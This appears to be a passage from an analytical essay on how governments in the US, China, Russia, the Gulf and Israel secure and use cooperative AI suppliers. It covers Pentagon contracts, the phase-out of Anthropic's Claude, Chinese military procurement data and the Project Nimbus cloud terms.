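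Yandex's parent company kept some of the engineers and a data centre in Finland, and took the name Nebius. It now rents out AI computing power, and in September 2025 it signed a contract with Microsoft worth $17.4 billion, about three times the price of the whole Russian business. Sanctions could also explain this difference, not just Kremlin control, because they stop the Russian company from buying Nvidia chips freely and selling to American customers, while Nebius can do both.

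The Russian state owns half of Sber plus one share. Sber is the country's largest bank and also develops the GigaChat family of models. The Kremlin has little reason to fear that Sber will refuse its demands, but controlling the company doesn't give Russia the chips restricted by export controls or bring back the many programmers who left after the invasion of Ukraine.

The Gulf states exercise similarly close control and have far more money. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of its president, chairs the AI company G42. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched in May 2025. Both companies can get far more capital and electricity than most start-ups can.

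The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia still need Washington's permission to buy the best chips. The Emirati company G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems as it sought American partners, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The two countries' rulers have little reason to fear that their own companies will refuse them, but the American government could stop their plans by withholding permission.

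Neither company has become a leading developer of frontier models. Royal control may be one reason, since ambitious researchers might prefer a company that isn't chaired by a ruler's relative. But both countries started with few experienced AI researchers, and Humain is less than two years old.

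## Whether loyal companies deliver what armies and security services want

A government that secures an AI company's cooperation still has to make the company's model useful. After the company signs a contract, engineers must install the model on a suitable network, and soldiers or analysts must work better with it than without it. A cooperative company makes the contract easier, but it may not help much with installation or use. Public records from the United States and China contain good evidence about contracts, some about installation and very little about performance.

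### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to find vehicles, people and other objects in drone footage with machine learning. Google worked on it under a contract reportedly worth $9 million. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and around a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

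Google's refusal didn't stop Maven, because the Pentagon carried on with other suppliers. Palantir now runs the Maven Smart System, which analyses intelligence and helps select targets. Palantir's Maven-related contracts are potentially worth more than $1 billion, according to *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Military Times. Nobody can say how good Maven would have been if Google's engineers had stayed.

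Google returned to military work in stages. In 2022 the Pentagon chose it as one of four companies for a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. When Hegseth launched GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI website, on December 9, 2025, Google's Gemini was the first model on it, as Grant describes in *Google Gemini First Out of the Gate for GenAI in the Military*.

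### What the companies accepted in 2026

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks within hours of Trump's order against Anthropic. The agreement let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the extracts OpenAI published bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After heavy criticism, the two sides added a term against intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also kept its own safety software and agreed to run the models only in the cloud, which makes it hard to put one inside a drone.

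The limit on weapons mostly repeats existing rules. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stood when it signed, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limit by rewriting its own policy. If that is right, OpenAI got something fairly close to what Anthropic wanted, and the Pentagon objected at least partly to a supplier setting the limits.

Google's terms were reportedly looser. The Information reported in April that Google had agreed to let its AI be used on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement says the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. Google also promised to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. The limits on surveillance and weapons record what the parties intended, but Google would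 have difficulty enforcing them.

The Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies on May 1, but not with Anthropic (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). Tom's Hardware names the seven as SpaceX (which owns xAI, the developer of Grok), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* counts eight, including Oracle. Some of these are mainly cloud or chip companies, so the Pentagon has fewer alternative frontier models than the number of agreements suggests.

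Employees objected again. ITZine's *Пентагон исключил Anthropic из списка подрядчиков и откажется от Claude за полгода* reports that staff at Google and OpenAI organised protests and petitions in February. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the company's agreement, and more than 600 Google employees asked their company to refuse classified work.

The protests may have helped to produce OpenAI's additional term on surveillance, but neither company withdrew. In 2018 Google could give up a small contract with little harm. By 2026 a company that withdrew risked being treated as Anthropic had been, and competitors were ready to take the work. Engineers who object can still leave, which could eventually hurt a company's models, but there is no public sign that enough have left to have that effect.

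### From a signature to a working system

Willing suppliers still took months to reach GenAI.mil. The Pentagon had expected to add Grok in early 2026, according to Grant, and OpenAI announced in February that ChatGPT was coming. Both arrived on August 31. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) attributes part of the wait for ChatGPT to months of security testing.

GenAI.mil is for unclassified work, including work with sensitive documents that the government does not release. The Pentagon certified its version of Gemini at Impact Level 5, the security standard for such material, according to Lopez in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Claude had received authorisation at that level in June 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. DefenseScoop reports that officials had planned to put Claude on the platform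 too, but the dispute stopped them. Anthropic, the least compliant company, had therefore already passed a test that would delay a more compliant one, because security testers check whether a system is safe to connect, regardless of how cooperative its maker is.

OpenAI says ChatGPT is mostly for office work on the platform, such as summarising policies, drafting procurement documents and preparing compliance checklists. It says the models have built-in safeguards and support "all lawful uses". The August announcement did not specify whether staff may use ChatGPT for intelligence analysis, targeting or weapons work, or whether earlier restrictions apply, according to NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok*. When NOTUS asked, a Pentagon official replied only that the tools were certified for Level 5.

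The Pentagon counted 1.5 million GenAI.mil users in June (Hale 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*) and 1.7 million, in a workforce of 3 million, by the end of August (Fortune 2026). In September the platform had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

These numbers are good evidence that the Pentagon has installed the system widely, but much weaker evidence of whether it helps. Someone who asks one question a week may count the same as someone who uses it all day. Some staff also have little choice about using it. One official says in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) that nobody may bring a document to his office without first running it through AI. That rule would raise the number of users even if the documents got no better.

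Military operations depend more on the classified networks, where the Pentagon wants AI to combine data and help commanders make decisions. When the Pentagon announced the May agreements, it was unclear when the models would be available on those networks (Obis, 2026, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*).

### Removing Claude during a war

Claude was the only AI model in the military's classified systems when Trump ordered agencies to drop it. xAI had signed an agreement to supply Grok for those systems, but ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm* cites sources who doubted that Grok could be an equivalent replacement for Claude.

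Military Times describes the order's effects on users in March. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Excel. Software developers lost Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and faced losing the AI agents they had built to sift data. Palantir had used Claude Code to build parts of Maven, so it had to rebuild those parts as well as change the model. The head of RunSafe Security, a government contractor, said certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

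Some officials deliberately delayed complying because they were still using Claude to automate tasks or expected the government to settle with Anthropic before the six months were over. Others complied because, as one put it, "no one wants to end their career over this". An IT contractor said specialists hated the order because they had only just got military users comfortable with AI.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, the day after Hegseth announced the designation. The military kept using Claude, and several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department was still using it in late September, including in operations against Iran (republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). Maven fed satellite images and drone footage into Claude and other models, which helped identify possible targets.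 Officials also used the technology to write one-page briefs for their superiors.

On October 5 the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, about five weeks after its own deadline. It gave the same statement to MeriTalk, which reported it in *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

Accounts differ on how long Claude remained in use in Maven. Vincent reports that on September 10 Emil Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of classified work had moved to other models, and that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". The BBC's sources described Claude as embedded in Maven until much later. Perhaps Michael meant the main system and the BBC's sources meant smaller tools connected to it, but the public evidence doesn't settle the question.

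He was also less categorical on November 20, when CNBC asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as ruling out "war activities", supply chain work and the things Anthropic refuses to do. His answer did not exclude other uses, such as finding software flaws with Mythos.

The army may have kept using Claude for seven months because the model was much better than the alternatives, as many of its users thought, or because it was too difficult to remove. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that AI models "are not just plug and play" and can be painful to take out once an organisation has built them into its systems. Probably both explanations are true, but we can't infer from either whether Claude made the targeting of Iranian sites more accurate.

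Those months also tested Michael's fear that a hostile supplier might fail the military in combat. American forces relied on Anthropic's model while the government was punishing the company and fighting it in court. None of these accounts describes Anthropic disrupting or withdrawing Claude, and the company had offered to help with the changeover. Other suppliers might not behave as well, but this is better evidence than the government had when it made the designation.

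### Whether the replacements work better

Michael told reporters that military users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. In March, a contractor had complained to Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both could be right, since the companies released new models in between. But Michael, who had written the memorandum justifying Anthropic's designation, had an interest in showing that the military could do without Claude, and the contractor had an interest in avoiding extra work.

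An anonymous official told Vincent that they pay for Claude at home and can do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The official blamed the way the Pentagon had set up GenAI.mil, which could not read their inbox, connect to other software or build agents. A better model would not fix these limits. Other units do build agents on the platform, so access may depend on where someone works.

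The Pentagon's best figures come from its own developers. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads its GenAI Task Force, says an agent his team built with the 101st Airborne Division cut a cybersecurity task from 100 hours to 15. Another tool, for the football World Cup, cut the time to write an incident report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*.

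These are large gains if they are typical, but Hetrick chose the examples and gave no error rates. If officers needed another 20 hours to check the agent's work on the cybersecurity task, the saving would fall from 85 hours to 65. A proper test would give the tool to some units but not to similar ones, then compare their speed and mistakes. The Pentagon may have run such a test in secret.

Hetrick attributes the results to developers who worked in a tent alongside the people they were helping. This kind of closeness between the army and its suppliers has little to do with whether a chief executive accepts every contract term.

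Michael's case for several suppliers is more convincing than his case against Anthropic. The leading model changes every few months, so an army that relies on one company may end up with a poor product even if the company is perfectly obedient. But the same reasoning suggests that excluding one of the best developers would hurt the Pentagon, because if Anthropic has the best model for some task next year, the Pentagon will have to use the second best.

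### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The government has also tried to influence what its suppliers' models say. On July 23, 2025, Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It tells agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles:

1. **Truth-seeking.** A model should answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty.
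2. **Ideological neutrality.** A model should be a nonpartisan tool. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into its answers, unless the user asks for such judgments or can readily see them.

Agencies must put these principles into their contracts. If a supplier breaks them and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model.

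A company can comply partly by disclosing how it instructs and tests its model, so it may not have to retrain it. The order also allows exceptions for national security systems, where the Pentagon has its own rules against "ideological tuning".

The order is milder than China's rules on chatbots because it covers only what the government buys. A company can sell a different model to everyone else or decline federal business. But training separate models is expensive, so a developer might instead adjust the one it sells to the public. In that case, a condition in a fairly small government contract would affect millions of private users.

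The second principle is also difficult to apply neutrally. The order's example of a dogma is "diversity, equity and inclusion", which Trump's party opposes, and officials appointed by the president will judge whether a supplier has complied. A model biased towards the government's opinions could pass this test and still be worse for intelligence analysis, because intelligence officers need to know when the government is wrong. The order does not require agencies to show that compliant models perform better.

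### Who supplies AI to the Chinese military

China's army publishes some of its contract awards. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a study from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) used 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024 to test whether military-civil fusion brings in private companies. They found the notices with keyword searches and language models, and checked a sample by hand.

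The notices named 1,560 winners. McFaul and his co-authors studied the 338 that won at least two contracts, counting a subsidiary's contracts under its parent company where they could identify the parent. They call a company a "nontraditional vendor" if it reports no state ownership. These vendors are the closest thing in the study to private firms.

| Type of supplier | Contracts won | Total stated value | Average stated value |
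|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | About 410 (calculated) | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Nontraditional vendors made up 72 percent of these suppliers and won almost half of the contracts, but received only 26 percent of the money. State-owned companies received 63 percent. The army appears to buy many small things from private firms and give its larger projects to the companies it has always used. The electronics group CETC won 90 contracts, the most of any state-owned company. Eleven of the 15 most successful suppliers were state-owned companies or research institutions tied to the defence sector.

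Most of the leading private suppliers do not build frontier models. iFlytek Digital, which has close ties to the speech-recognition company iFlytek, won 20 contracts. It sold speech processing, translation and a decision-support system to the army. PIESAT processes satellite data, and JOUAV makes drones. Tengden supplied a complete weapon system, the TB-001 drone, which Defense One (2025) describes as one of the first known cases of a private company doing so.

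McFaul and colleagues argue that private firms compete well because they won 61 percent of the contracts they bid for, compared with 63 percent for state-owned companies. This is weak evidence, because each notice lists only the three most competitive bids, so the win rates leave out every bid that placed fourth or lower. The study also doesn't establish that government policy led these firms to bid. They may simply have wanted the money, or the reputation of being a military supplier.

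The number of notices rose 20 percent, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, although the study reports a 16 percent rise. Their stated value rose 12.5 percent.

The 2,090 notices that give a value total only $535.5 million over two years, less than the combined $800 million ceiling of the Pentagon's four AI agreements of July 2025. This comparison doesn't show that China spends less on military AI, because the study leaves out classified contracts, which probably include the most important ones. Some notices from early 2023 are also missing, and many companies' owners are hard to identify. A firm that reports no state ownership may still have informal ties to the state.

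Above all, an award notice shows that a company won a contract, not whether it delivered the system, whether a unit installed it or whether it worked. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, from the same research centre, examines what the army asked for, including tools to support commanders' decisions, improve sensors and combine data from many sources. These requests are a good guide to the army's ambitions, but they do not show whether the systems it received were any good.

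The evidence of results is better for the police. Beraja and colleagues found signs that facial recognition reduced unrest where police had bought more of it. But facial recognition is an older technology, and their studies do not compare obedient suppliers with independent ones.

### DeepSeek and the army

The award notices end in December 2024, just before DeepSeek's R1 model made the company famous. Reuters examined later patents, research papers and procurement records, and reported in October 2025 that about a dozen army tenders that year mentioned DeepSeek. The state-owned weapons maker Norinco had already presented the P60, a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek to perform combat-support tasks on its own. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that a DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human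 planners 48 hours.

The tenders show that army buyers want DeepSeek's models. Norinco's vehicle suggests that a supplier has installed one, at least in a product for display. The university claims that its system is fast, but its own researchers tested it, and fast assessments are useful only if they are right. Reuters could not establish how much of this technology the army was actually using. Chinese military hospitals have also said they run DeepSeek's models, though for more ordinary work.

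An American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services and would probably continue to do so. The official did not publish evidence that others could check.

Military use of DeepSeek's models does not alone prove that the company is helping the military, because anyone can download the model weights. In 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted Meta's Llama model for military questions, although Meta is an American company with no loyalty to Beijing and its terms prohibited military use. An army with competent engineers can therefore use an open model even if its developer objects. It would need the developer's cooperation for other things, such as early access to unreleased models, help with a difficult installation, or a version trained on secret data. The public evidence does not show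 whether DeepSeek has provided any of these.

### Israel's foreign suppliers

Israel has strong technology companies, but its government and army rely on American ones for much of their cloud computing. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply the Israeli government with cloud services, including AI tools. Neither company owes Israel political loyalty, so Israeli officials tried to use the contract to make them reliable suppliers.

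The Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported the terms in October 2025 from leaked documents. Google and Amazon may not suspend Israel's access or restrict how it uses their products, even if it breaks their ordinary terms of service. The companies must also secretly warn Israel if a foreign court orders them to hand over Israeli data and keep the order secret. The warning is a payment to Israel based on the foreign country's telephone code, so an order from Italy, whose code is 39, would mean a payment of 3,900 shekels. Both companies denied evading their legal obligations.

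Microsoft also bid for Nimbus but lost, partly because it rejected some of Israel's demands, according to the same reporting. It still sold services to the Israeli military under other contracts. In August 2025 the three outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers in Europe. Microsoft reviewed its business records and found evidence supporting parts of the report. On September 25 it disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the defence ministry, saying it does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Employees had protested for months, and Microsoft had fired some of them.

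Microsoft's withdrawal seems to have done little more than inconvenience Unit 8200. The unit reportedly moved its data within days of the August report, before Microsoft acted, and planned to put it on Amazon's servers. Israel's alternative was therefore another American company, which had already promised not to cut it off.

This arrangement gives Israel firmer promises than the Pentagon had from Anthropic, without a party committee or an ownership stake. But Google and Amazon remain subject to American law. If the US government ordered them to stop serving an Israeli unit, they could hardly use a contract with Israel as grounds to refuse, and Israel would have far less leverage over them than the US government has.
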